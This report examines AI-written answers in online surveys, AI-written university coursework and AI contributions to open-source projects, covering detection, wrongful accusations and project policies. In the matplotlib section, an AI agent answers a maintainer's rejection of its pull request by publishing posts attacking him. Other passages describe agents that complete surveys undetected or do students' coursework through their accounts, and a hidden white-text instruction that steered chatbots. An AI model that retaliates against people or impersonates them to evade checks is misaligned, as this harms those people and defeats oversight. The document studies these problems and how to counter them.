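The answers themselves also don't reliably reveal agents. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detectors on three kinds of AI use. The detectors could identify fully generated answers and some of the answers that AI had revised, but they did little better than chance when an agent completed the whole survey. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average AUC for agents from 0.61 to 0.75. Even then, a detector would rate a randomly chosen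 human as more likely to be AI than a randomly chosen agent about a quarter of the time.

### Whether agents are already common in surveys

Westwood showed that an agent can take surveys undetected, but that isn't evidence that many agents do. Xu and Malkin found no sign of agents in their 2025 data, though agents that browse the web were not yet widely available at the time.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have some interest in defending online surveys. But part of their case has independent support. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman, who found that respondents who looked like bots were often people abroad with little English,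 filling in surveys for money.

For a researcher buying data today, the choice of platform probably matters more than any single check. That could change quickly if running an agent starts to cost less than a survey pays.

### AI answers in data labelled as human

AI answers do the most damage when nobody removes them. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, of whom 100 had collected written answers from paid workers. Forty-four of these had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them in the data without any special treatment. The other 56 may have had no AI answers or may have missed them. (Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey too.)

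How much AI answers distort a survey result depends on how many there are and how much they differ from people's own answers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 29.6% of people not suspected of using AI wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11.1% of suspected AI users. If those rates held generally, the result would be 28% in a survey where 8% of answers came from AI, a minor error. If 84% of answers came from AI, the result would be 14%, less than half the true figure.

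The difference between those two rates may be partly a difference between survey platforms, since 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. This could also explain why the suspected AI users did worse on a reading comprehension question that leading chatbots answered correctly.

AI answers also tend to resemble one another. A researcher who receives 200 similar answers may report a consensus among respondents when most of the answers came from the same few models.

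When annotators, whom researchers pay to label or write examples, paste in a model's answers, researchers end up using models' output to train or evaluate other models. Of the 100 experienced researchers whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed, 58 had used paid workers to evaluate models' output and 38 to produce training data. Suppose a model agrees with people's real labels 70% of the time and with labels pasted from a similar model 95% of the time. If 30% of the "human" labels are pasted, the model's measured agreement with humans will be 77.5% instead of 70%.

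Collecting data in person, as researchers did for the TwiceTold stories, avoids most of this but would be slow and expensive for a survey of thousands.

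## AI-written coursework

Teachers grade an essay on the assumption that the student wrote it and that it therefore shows what the student can do. A teacher who assigns an essay on the causes of the First World War wants to find out whether the student understands them, not to obtain the essay itself. Employers later read the grade as evidence of ability.

If an agent wrote the essay, the mark mostly measures the agent. Suppose that one student would score 75 unaided and another 45, on a course with 60% coursework and a 40% exam. If both submit agent-written coursework that earns 68, their final marks are 70.8 and 58.8, and the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 12. An employer who sees only the final marks can't work out the original gap. The first risk listed in *The perfect storm*, a report on assessment in UK universities, is that when nobody can reliably verify AI use, it becomes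 harder to say what an assessment is evidence of.

Unlike a bug fix, coursework is also meant to make the student read and think. A student who submits an agent's essay skips that work, whether or not the teacher uses the mark.

### Agents that take the whole course

In February 2026 Advait Paliwal, who had left a master's programme at Brown University, launched Einstein, an agent built to connect to Canvas, which many universities use to run their courses. Its website, quoted in Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein*, claimed that it logs in every day, watches lectures, writes papers, joins discussions and submits homework automatically. According to 404 Media's *What’s the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, its developers also said it could take tests. These are sales claims and don't show what marks Einstein's work would get.

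A student who submits a chatbot's essay still has to open the assignment and upload the file. In an online course, the teacher can also see logins, quiz attempts and discussion posts, and may notice when a student who never watches lectures submits an excellent essay. An agent like Einstein also produces the logins and posts. It works through the student's account, so the record makes the student look diligent even if they have never seen the work. McMaster University warns in its guidance on agents that students may appear successful while losing the practice that online activities are meant to provide.

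Anna Mills, who teaches English at the College of Marin, asked OpenAI, Perplexity, Google and Anthropic to make their browser agents refuse to complete assignments on course platforms, according to Educators Technology's *Agentic AI in Education Guide* (2026). Michael Wagner of Drexel University replied to the alarm about Einstein that the underlying technology is open source and available to any student. Refusals would probably stop many students who act on impulse the night before a deadline, but not those willing to install an open-source agent.

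### How many students submit AI text

The best recent figures come from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank, which polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Most of that isn't provenance laundering:

| Use of AI for assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
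|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Suggesting ideas for research | 40% | 46% |
| Structuring thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Generating text and editing it with a digital tool | 17% | 22% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

The share of students who had included AI text directly was 12%, up from 8% in the 2025 survey and 3% in 2024. Students could choose several answers, so the share who had put AI text into their work, edited or not, is between 25% and 54%.

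These figures don't show how many students misled a teacher. Some courses now encourage or require AI, and the question covered anything students had ever done, so a student who used AI for one paragraph counts the same as one who used it throughout a degree. But people also tend to underreport cheating. The survey also can't show how many of the 40% who asked AI for research ideas handed in an argument that was mostly the model's.

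About 42% of students think AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, which gives them a reason to submit it. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, spoke to over 300 students and staff. Its report, *Making AI work for students* (2026), found that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge those assessments are meant to test.

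### Recorded misconduct

Universities prove very few cases of AI cheating. UK universities recorded almost 7,000 proven cases in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before, according to NDTV's *Nearly 7,000 UK University Students Caught Cheating Using AI* (2025). The figures come from a Guardian investigation to which 131 of 155 universities responded. AcademicJobs reports a projected rate of 7.5 per 1,000 for the following year.

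HEPI's 2024 survey found that 3% of students had included AI text directly. That is 30 per 1,000, about six times that year's rate of 5.1 proven cases per 1,000. For the next year, the figures were 80 per 1,000 and a projected 7.5, a ratio of about 11. Both comparisons are rough, but they suggest that proven cases rose more slowly than the practice did. Comparing HEPI's 12% with the 5.1 would give a ratio of about 24, but those two figures are two years apart.

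Part of the gap comes from how universities record cases. AcademicJobs reports that over 27% of universities didn't record AI misconduct separately. In Ireland, the University of Galway accounts for 298 of the 416 suspected cases in the Irish Examiner's *416 cases of students suspected of using AI to cheat*. Galway is one of the few Irish universities that count such cases, so its high total probably doesn't mean its students are much more dishonest than others.

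The larger part is probably the difficulty of proof. The Office for Students says it is usually impossible to establish conclusively whether a student followed the AI policy. Will Teague, a history professor at Angelo State University in Texas, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that he knew he was getting AI submissions, but that knowing it was different from proving it. Traditional plagiarism is easier to prove because a plagiarism checker can show a panel the copied source. The Guardian's *Revealed* put it at 15.2 proven cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, down from 19 previously. Some students have presumably switched to AI, which leaves no copied source to find.

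### What markers notice

In a 2024 study, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to real exams without telling the markers. The markers missed 94% of them, as AcademicJobs notes, and on average gave the AI answers higher marks than real students' answers. The study measured only what markers reported, and they may have suspected more, since a marker with doubts but no evidence has good reason to say nothing.

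An Open University study asked 43 markers to grade almost 1,000 scripts and flag any they suspected were AI-generated. The markers missed some AI scripts and wrongly flagged some human ones. FE Week reports that they flagged human work because the "hallmarks" of AI scripts, such as superficial answers that drift from the question, are also common among weaker students. The AI scripts did worst on tasks that asked students to write for a particular audience or reflect on their own work experience. The Open University concluded that detecting misuse isn't feasible and takes up a lot of staff time, and that institutions should redesign their questions instead.

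Both studies used older models. Today's models write better, less superficial answers, so an unaided marker would probably do worse at spotting them, but a marker with one of the best current detectors would probably do much better on plain AI text. An agent with access to a student's invented work history could also write a convincing reflection on it, so redesigned questions may not stay difficult for long.

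### Hidden text at Alcorn State

Jason Gibson, who teaches history at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, asked two summer classes to compare the Industrial Revolution with today's digital age as part of their midterm. He hid a sentence in white text in the online instructions. According to SuperTalk, it told the reader to work "Madagascar" into the answer nonsensically. Thirty-two of his 35 students did so, AfroTech reports, and failed that part of the exam.

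This is strong evidence, for much the same reason as the hidden phrases in peer review. Hardly anyone would mention Madagascar in that essay, and 32 nonsensical mentions would not occur by chance. The word shows that a student pasted the instructions into a chatbot and didn't read the answer carefully. Gibson said that all 32 had used AI to generate their entire response, which is likely, though the word alone doesn't prove it. The method also puts honest students at risk, because a screen reader can read white text aloud and a blind student might reasonably follow the instruction.

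The other three students may have written their own answers, or noticed the odd word and deleted it, so 91% is a minimum for these two classes. The story spread because that figure was so high, which makes the figure a poor guide to other courses. Oswalt and Williams report that Gibson said he wouldn't use the method again.

Fortune (2026) reports that the marks on a difficult midterm at Brown University were distributed so strangely that Roberto Serrano's graders ran the questions through ChatGPT. It gave a convoluted argument for a problem with a much simpler proof, and the same argument appeared in dozens of students' exams. This is strong evidence that students in the class used ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that any particular student did, since that student could have found the long proof alone or copied it from a friend. Serrano let the midterm stand and told the students that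 they would take the final in person.

### Students wrongly accused

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator reviews students' complaints about universities in England and Wales. Its *AI and academic misconduct* includes a case in which a university accused an autistic student of including large sections of AI text in an essay. The student denied it and submitted their planning and notes. They had recently been bereaved and, with anxiety and depression, couldn't attend the hearing. The panel compared the essay with the student's other work and gave it zero.

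The university's detector had previously flagged another essay that the university accepted was the student's own work. The second flag was therefore weaker evidence than it looked, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once may well do so again. The OIA upheld the complaint because the panel hadn't properly considered the notes and hadn't shown the student all the work it used for comparison. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct.

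Orion Newby sued Adelphi University in New York after it found that he had used AI to write an essay. He said he had written it with help from the university's own tutors. His parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Newsday reports that in January 2026 a judge called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record.

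CBS News says the court found that Newby hadn't used AI, but lawyers' summaries describe a narrower ruling. Steptoe says the university had ignored the student's evidence, and LCW says the administrator who made the finding also handled the appeal. In February an appeal court upheld the University of Minnesota's expulsion of another student, because substantial evidence supported the decision (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). Courts in such cases mostly review how a university reached its conclusion, so a student's victory or defeat is only indirect evidence of who wrote the work.

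Nobody knows how common wrongful accusations are. The Australian Catholic University said it dismissed about a quarter of its misconduct referrals in 2024 after investigation, and immediately dropped any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence (RNZ, 2025). That share isn't a reliable measure of wrongful accusations, because the university may have cleared some students who used AI and found some innocent students guilty. Even students who are cleared have had to defend themselves. In HEPI's survey, 42% of students said the risk of a cheating accusation made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who had never used AI for an assignment described a "constant worry" about detectors.

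### Invented references in three Dutch cases

In summer 2026 the Netherlands' Council of State, its highest court for education disputes, ruled on the cases of three students whose work contained false references. *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules*, in the Eindhoven student newspaper Cursor, explains how their cases differed.

A Groningen student said he had written his own reference list and that errors appeared when he asked ChatGPT to reorganise it. He had an earlier version without the errors. The university pointed to three sources cited in the main text but missing from the list and concluded that AI had invented them. The judge found all three online, so the student won.

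A Rotterdam student had ChatGPT generate her whole bibliography. Her course allowed AI only with a statement giving the prompts and what she had used from the answers. She submitted one incomplete statement and left the other out, and she lost her case. A Maastricht student denied using AI and blamed her errors on incomplete notes, a poor internet connection and dyslexia. She gave the court her notes, but the errors weren't in them, and she also lost.

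The notes and drafts mattered because there was a specific explanation to check against them. The Maastricht ruling is still uncomfortable because the court said that universities must prove AI fraud beyond reasonable doubt, yet according to Cursor there was no conclusive evidence and fraud was only the best explanation. The best explanation can still leave plenty of doubt. In England and Wales, universities usually need to show only that misconduct is more likely than not, so the standard of proof gives innocent students less protection there.

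### Detectors and drafts

Universities can respond to AI-written coursework by trying to establish who wrote it or by testing what the student knows. Detectors take the first approach, but even a very good one will wrongly flag many students across a whole university. If its false positive rate is 0.1% and each student submits 30 essays over a degree, it will wrongly flag about 3% of honest students at least once, or roughly 600 in a university of 20,000. If the errors cluster on students with an unusual writing style, it will wrongly flag fewer students, but some of them several times.

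Josh Fleming, director of strategy at the Office for Students, said detectors aren't reliable enough to use in discipline, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英格兰高校监管机构警告AI作弊，要求大学增加纸笔考试与口头答辩* (2026). Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts with Turnitin, best known as a plagiarism checker (Times Higher Education, *More universities end Turnitin contracts as concerns mount*, 2026).

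Drafts and edit histories show how a text developed. The OIA's *Casework note* advises universities to ask for them, and to explain what they think a file's metadata shows so that the student can respond. It also says the burden of proof is on the university. Routinely requiring drafts would weaken that protection, because a student who writes in one sitting or loses a laptop would have nothing to show. It would also do little to stop someone whose agent can type an essay into a document over several evenings.

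### Oral examinations

An oral examination, or viva, tests whether a student understands the work at the time of the exam, but it doesn't establish who wrote it. A student can defend an agent's essay well after studying it for an hour, and a student who wrote every word may understand little of it. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) argues that the gap between submitting work and understanding it is older than AI.

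Delay makes a viva less reliable. One university held a viva long after an international student had submitted their work, then gave them zero. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the university relied on the viva alone and never let the student explain how they had worked. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another student, a non-native English speaker, who said in a viva that they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to AI paraphrasing, and the OIA partly upheld the student's complaint.

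Real admissions can settle cases. Another student told examiners in a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation, which they had not disclosed on the declaration form. They received a zero and complained that they got no credit for honesty, but the OIA let the mark stand. The decision was reasonable, but it gives other students a reason not to admit using AI. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which covers the procedures of all 140 UK universities, found that universities increasingly rely on declarations, vivas and admissions, with fewer safeguards than student unions might expect.

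Vivas also take time. At 15 minutes each, examining 300 students on a single assignment would take one examiner 75 hours. Examining a random 10% would take 7.5 hours. If every assignment carried that 10% chance, a student with 20 assignments would have an 88% chance of at least one viva (1 − 0.9²⁰). With random selection, being invited doesn't imply suspicion, and students with an unusual writing style are no more likely to be chosen than anyone else. Nervous students and those working in a second language would still be at a disadvantage unless examiners made allowances.

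### Supervised exams

Supervised assessments give the best evidence that students did the work themselves, because someone watches them do it. The Office for Students says these secure assessments will often be the most effective, and it has threatened to fine universities that fail to prevent AI misuse.

In 2024, 78% of UK universities set remote online exams, but only 10% had remote invigilation, which usually means watching students through their cameras and screens. Phil Newton of Swansea University collected the figures through information requests, and the Chinese site 凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026) describes them in its account of his report for the think tank Policy Exchange. The report argues that unsupervised online exams already fail regulatory requirements, according to MLex's *UK universities need stronger exam regulation to keep pace with AI* (2026). By December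 2025, 65% of students in HEPI's survey agreed that their assessment had changed a lot because of AI.

The main objection to exams is that they test a different skill from coursework. Nobody can do three months of archival research in a three-hour exam, and a student who writes slowly may be an excellent historian. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost calls exams without technology a poor test of students' skills. Supervision can also fail. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) describes a New Zealand case as "the tip of the iceberg". However, invigilators can check for glasses more easily than markers can detect an AI's ideas in an essay.

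### Allowing AI

A teacher can also permit AI and ask students to disclose their use of it. The work then shows what a student can produce with AI, which many employers want to know. But if the mark still depends on how much the student did alone, the student gains by understating how much the AI did, and the teacher usually can't check.

The University of Bath avoids this with a "two lane model" (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026, *Making AI work for students*). Each assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free environment or assumes that students will use AI. In the second lane, students who don't mention using AI mislead nobody, but the teacher has to set tasks on which a student who understands the subject does better than one who just forwards the question to an agent. Such tasks are hard to design, and they get harder with each new AI model.

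Which AI a student can afford also matters. In HEPI's survey, 59% of students from better-off households had used AI to generate text that year, compared with 51% of those from poorer ones. Only 38% of students said their institution provided AI tools. If a course assumes everyone has an agent, a student with a paid subscription may get a higher mark than an equally able one using a free version. Universities can reduce that advantage by giving every student the same tool, though they can't stop anyone from using a better one at home.

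## Disputes and rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects can't supervise their contributors as they work. Anyone with an account can usually open a pull request, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to decide whether to spend an evening reading it. Agents have cut the time it takes to produce a plausible change from days to minutes, but checking one still takes a maintainer about as long as before. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a popular command-line tool, wrote in their rules that "review is the bottleneck". In *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), Yang, He and Zhou found similar complaints when they studied the rules of 67 prominent projects.

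### How effort used to filter submissions

Suppose 100 people consider contributing a fix to a project. Twenty care enough about the project to spend ten hours on a fix, and half of their fixes would be good. The other 80 mainly want their name on a well-known project. They would spend an hour at most, and only 5% of their fixes would be good. A maintainer has 20 hours to review fixes, and each takes an hour.

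| | Writing a fix takes ten hours | Writing a fix takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes submitted | 20 | 100 |
| Good fixes among them | 10 | 14 |
| Hours needed to review them all | 20 | 100 |
| Good fixes found in 20 hours, reviewing at random | 10 | About 3 |

Nobody in this example lies. A fix used to take ten hours of work, which kept out people who didn't much care whether their fix was any good. Agents removed that barrier. The project now receives more good fixes than before, but its maintainers find fewer of them.

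Maintainers can screen submissions better than chance by rejecting obviously bad work at a glance, but agents' work rarely looks obviously bad. The developers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, complained that people had used AI to produce tidy, well-presented code that "did nothing it said it did".

Some of these submissions are enormous, but most are much smaller. Talk Python's *AI Contributions and Maintainer Load in Open Source* (2026) describes a maintainer waking up to 13,000 new lines that nobody had asked for. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The median one added 33 lines. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

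Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any, and two projects accounted for 42% of the total. But the search couldn't find AI work that maintainers closed without labelling it, so the problem is probably more widespread than these figures suggest.

### An agent takes a beginner's task

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, the Python plotting library. The request addressed an issue (a public note describing a bug or a wanted change) that the maintainers had labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). The task was to replace one function with a faster equivalent. According to its blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent first ran a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function, and this broke the build almost immediately. The revised version changed only three files.

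Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the account's website identified it as an AI agent and the issue was for human contributors. The agent then published posts attacking him. One of them, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), argues that maintainers should judge code on its merit, and complains that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but rejected the agent's 36%. The pull request's 36% figure came from benchmarks in the original issue, as a saved copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* shows, and Shambaugh had run those benchmarks himself.

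Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that he found the improvement and that writing up the issue took him longer than making the change would have. He left the change undone so that a new programmer could learn how to contribute, with help from the maintainers. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone. A human beginner would have been disappointed but would have learned something from the review.

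The maintainers could apply their rule only because they could tell from the agent's website that it was an AI. If the agent's owner had submitted the same edits from a personal account, Shambaugh would have seen what looked like a beginner working on an easy issue. He might well have spent an hour coaching someone who had never read the code. PC Gamer reports that matplotlib already receives submissions both from agents and from people who copy AI output.

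Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now forbids agents from commenting or opening issues or pull requests, and warns that maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests on beginner issues. The pull request template also includes a question about whether and how the contributor used AI. These rules give honest people clear instructions, but someone can get past them by leaving the answer blank, because a change of a few lines gives a detector almost nothing to analyze. False answers are hardest to notice on beginner issues because maintainers expect those contributors to be unknown and inexperienced.

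### The open-tv pull request

The disputed 95-file pull request that Horikawa and colleagues describe was for a media player called open-tv. The contributor admitted only to using autocompletion. Whoever wrote the code, its size was a good reason for the maintainer to close the pull request. Reading the 8,770 new lines once would take 29 hours at 300 lines an hour. A limit on the size of unsolicited changes would have let the maintainer reject it without accusing the contributor.

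Even by the contributor's own account, their use of AI could break some projects' rules. Spec Kit, a GitHub project, requires contributors to disclose "any kind of AI assistance", which covers autocompletion. Other projects ask only about "significant" or "substantial" use, and a contributor could honestly believe that autocompletion doesn't count.

### curl's bug bounty

curl is a tool for transferring data that a huge amount of other software relies on. For six years its developers paid people who reported security flaws, and they investigated those reports before other work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, began complaining about AI-generated reports in January 2024. RedMonk, an analyst firm, gives his estimates for mid-2025: about 20% of submissions were AI slop, and only 5% identified a real vulnerability.

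Judging by these figures, removing all the recognised slop would have helped only a little. Of every 100 reports, 5 were real, 20 were slop and 75 were wrong or unimportant for other reasons. Without the slop, the developers would still have read 16 reports for each real vulnerability, instead of 20. Some of the other 75 may also have been AI-written, but the money probably attracted weak reports of every kind.

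In May 2025 Stenberg added a checkbox for reporters to disclose whether they had used AI, which RedMonk says didn't help. Someone still has to investigate a report with the box ticked, and a person inventing a vulnerability for money has little reason to tick it. In January 2026, after seven reports in 16 hours contained no vulnerabilities, Stenberg ended the bounty, saying it gave people too strong an incentive to make up problems in bad faith.

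Stenberg doesn't object to all use of AI. Joshua Rogers sent him a long list of possible problems found with AI-assisted tools, which led to fixes for 50 real bugs. A rule based only on whether AI was used would have treated his list the same way as the invented reports.

### A 19,000-line change to Node.js

Matteo Collina is a member of the technical steering committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers. He proposed adding a virtual file system to Node.js in a pull request of about 19,000 lines across 100 files, built largely with Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026). A reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need about 63 hours to read it once.

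Collina has been open about this, so it isn't provenance laundering. In his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, he says that he designed the architecture and checked every line, while the AI did repetitive work such as writing tests and documentation. He adds that the feature would never have happened without AI.

Another Node.js contributor, Fedor Indutny, started a petition asking the committee to vote against AI-assisted development. More than 80 developers signed it, according to Yang and colleagues. The petition, *No AI code in Node.js Core*, argues that people carefully wrote the core by hand over many years, that servers everywhere depend on it, and that accepting AI-generated rewrites would damage its reputation.

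This dispute would remain even if every contributor were honest. The petitioners objected even though they knew where the code came from and that an experienced developer took responsibility for it. One of their objections was legal and concerned a document that contributors to Node.js and many other projects agree to.

### The Developer Certificate of Origin

The Linux kernel's developers introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin in 2004. Contributors usually agree to it by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each commit. By doing so, they certify that at least one of these is true:

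- They created the contribution, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- It is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit it.
- Someone else who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

Contributors who sign the certificate also accept that the contribution and their sign-off become a permanent public record. The certificate doesn't require them to state what tools they used or whether they understand the code, so a sign-off on an agent's work doesn't show that an agent was used.

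The third option covers relayed work. A developer can pass on a colleague's patch only if the colleague has certified it, so a person vouches for the work at every step. Because a model can't certify anything, anyone relaying an agent's work has to use one of the first two options.

The first option fits Collina fairly well, since he designed the feature. It fits much less well if the person's whole contribution was a one-sentence request, because it is hard to say which part of the code that person created. The person signing may also lack the right to submit the code, since models sometimes reproduce code from their training data almost word for word, and the signer usually can't tell. Unlike the second option, the first makes no allowance for honest ignorance about the licence of earlier work.

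Organisations disagree about whether to accept AI-assisted contributions. The executive director of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js, said that its lawyers were comfortable with them under the certificate. The Linux Foundation also accepts AI-generated code if the licensing is in order, according to RedMonk. The maintainers of QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, decline AI-generated contributions because they consider the copyright and licence status of a model's output "ill-defined".

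### Prohibition

Legal worries are one of the main reasons projects ban AI. NetBSD, a free operating system, presumes model-written code is "tainted" and bars its developers from committing it without written approval. NetBSD has a permissive licence, so copying in code with a stricter licence, such as the GPL, could create serious problems. In the forum thread *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, a Godot maintainer worries about "poisoning" the code with parts that nobody can copyright. Godot bans fully AI-generated contributions but allows AI assistance if the contributor discloses it.

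Other projects ban or discourage AI-written contributions for different reasons. When Gentoo Linux banned them in 2024, it also cited quality and the environmental impact of training models. The maintainers of Immich, a photo storage program, ask people not to submit model-written pull requests because these need too much back-and-forth.

RedMonk calls enforcement of these bans "largely symbolic", since maintainers can't reliably detect AI code. That seems too dismissive, because a ban still stops people who follow rules, and each one it stops helps a project worried about copyright. A ban does much less to keep out careless contributors, who are also the least likely to read the rules.

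Platforms can make a ban on AI harder to enforce. Since May 2025, GitHub users have been able to have Copilot write issues that appear under their own names with no sign of AI, according to RedMonk. The maintainers of Zig, a programming language with a strict ban, moved the project from GitHub to Codeberg, a nonprofit host, and expected fewer violations there.

### Mandatory disclosure

Maintainers who require disclosure mostly want to know how closely to check a change. Spec Kit's maintainers say they can't judge this without disclosure. The maintainers of Deno, a JavaScript runtime, promise not to penalize AI use but will reject a pull request if they suspect undisclosed use. This policy should encourage disclosure, but honest contributors whose writing resembles AI's could also have their work rejected.

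*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes several contradictory rules for disclosing AI use. Apache Kafka asks for a "Co-Authored-By" line or a similar one. RustPython requires an "Assisted-by" line and forbids "Co-authored-by", which many agents add by default. The Linux kernel has stopped requiring the model's name, to avoid giving companies free advertising.

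The maintainers of Requests, a widely used Python library, go further and tell contributors to remove any line crediting a model as co-author and to "take full ownership of every line". Brethorst (2025), writing for the Open Transit Software Foundation, advises people who use AI to delete its redundant comments and wordy variable names and make the result look like their own code. Contributors who follow this advice remove evidence of the code's origin at a project's request, and they mislead nobody if the maintainers have decided that they don't need to know where the code came from.

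### Understanding and responsibility

The most common condition is that a person must understand the contribution and answer for it. Oh My Zsh's maintainers say they are interested in accountability, not in "policing tooling". CloudNativePG, a database project, warns contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. curl applies the same licensing and quality requirements to code whether or not AI helped write it.

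These maintainers can ask why a contributor chose one approach over another and close the pull request if the answer is poor, so they don't have to prove where the change came from. Brethorst explicitly requires contributors to be able to explain every part of their code.

But a contributor can relay the question to the agent and paste back its answer. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, complain that review can become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". This may be why some projects that accept AI code ban AI text in conversation. The developers of Jellyfin, a media server, prohibit model output in issues, comments and pull request descriptions. Most of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues examined permit AI in code, but 27.8% forbid it in communication and 13.9% permit it there.

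A ban on AI in comments depends on contributors' honesty as much as a ban on AI code does. A maintainer could get better evidence from a short live call, as a teacher does from an oral exam, but few volunteer maintainers have time to interview every contributor.

### Ghostty, from disclosure to vouching

In August 2025, Mitchell Hashimoto began requiring contributors to Ghostty, the terminal program he created, to disclose any AI assistance. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reproduces a later version of the policy, which required contributors to name the tool and state how much it had done. It also barred them from submitting changes they couldn't explain without AI's help.

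The maintainers knew from disclosures which pull requests involved AI, but they still had to read them. In January 2026 Hashimoto restricted AI use to maintainers and to issues the project had already accepted, and said people who submitted bad AI work would be banned permanently. Many of Ghostty's maintainers use AI daily, and he described the rule as an "anti-idiot stance", not an anti-AI one.

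Ghostty also has a public "denouncement list" of people who have submitted clearly AI-generated slop. The list blocks their future contributions, and other projects can use it. Hashimoto then built Vouch, which Ghostty uses, to let projects vouch for people as well as denounce them. A project can require contributors to have someone vouch for them before they take certain actions, such as opening a pull request. Yang and colleagues describe how projects could also recognise one another's decisions, so that a contributor trusted by one could join another more easily.

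Vouching partly replaces the barrier that agents removed. Newcomers used to spend ten hours writing code, and now they have to earn a maintainer's trust. Vouching doesn't show who wrote the code, and a trusted contributor can submit an agent's work as easily as before, but they could lose that trust if caught. In the earlier model of the incentive to conceal, vouching increases the penalty for being caught, and a list shared between projects increases it further.

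Sharing lists between projects makes mistakes more harmful. If open-tv's maintainer had put the contributor on a shared list, and the contributor was telling the truth about autocompletion, other projects would have excluded an innocent person. Vouching also favours people who already know someone, which disadvantages the beginners that matplotlib was trying to attract.

Some maintainers have stopped accepting outside contributions. Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing tool tldraw, now automatically closes every external pull request. He had discovered that some of the worst came from contributors giving their agents badly written issues that his own AI scripts had produced. If AI was writing both the issues and the code, he asked, why would he want someone else to write the code at all?

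### How common each rule is

Few popular open-source projects have an AI policy that outsiders can easily find. Hora and colleagues found policies for 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, about 12%, and added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organisations.

| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
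| Requires a person to review, understand or test the work | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% |
| States that disclosure isn't required | 4.6% |
| Holds the contributor responsible | 43.4% |

The policies are new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules, 84 date from 2026, and about half have already changed. The usual penalty for slop is closing the pull request, followed by banning the contributor. Only three policies mention publicly denouncing people.

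Yang and colleagues sorted their 67 projects by the reasoning behind the rules. Forty accept AI under specific conditions, 14 (21%) treat it as a risk to keep out, and 13 rely on their ordinary quality standards. The 21% is higher than the 14.9% above, but the researchers found some projects by following links from one AI policy to another, and they didn't intend to estimate how common each approach is. Many projects also mix approaches. Of the 40 that accept AI under conditions, 43% still exclude some kinds of AI work, such as fully generated pull requests.

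Hora and colleagues see no sign of a move towards bans, because 78% of the 118 policies in their earlier study allowed AI, compared with 83.3% in their later one. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the earlier study counted policies that "discourage" AI and the later one counted those that "forbid" it. The later study also searched instruction files for coding agents, which projects hostile to AI are less likely to have.

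### Whether contributors comply

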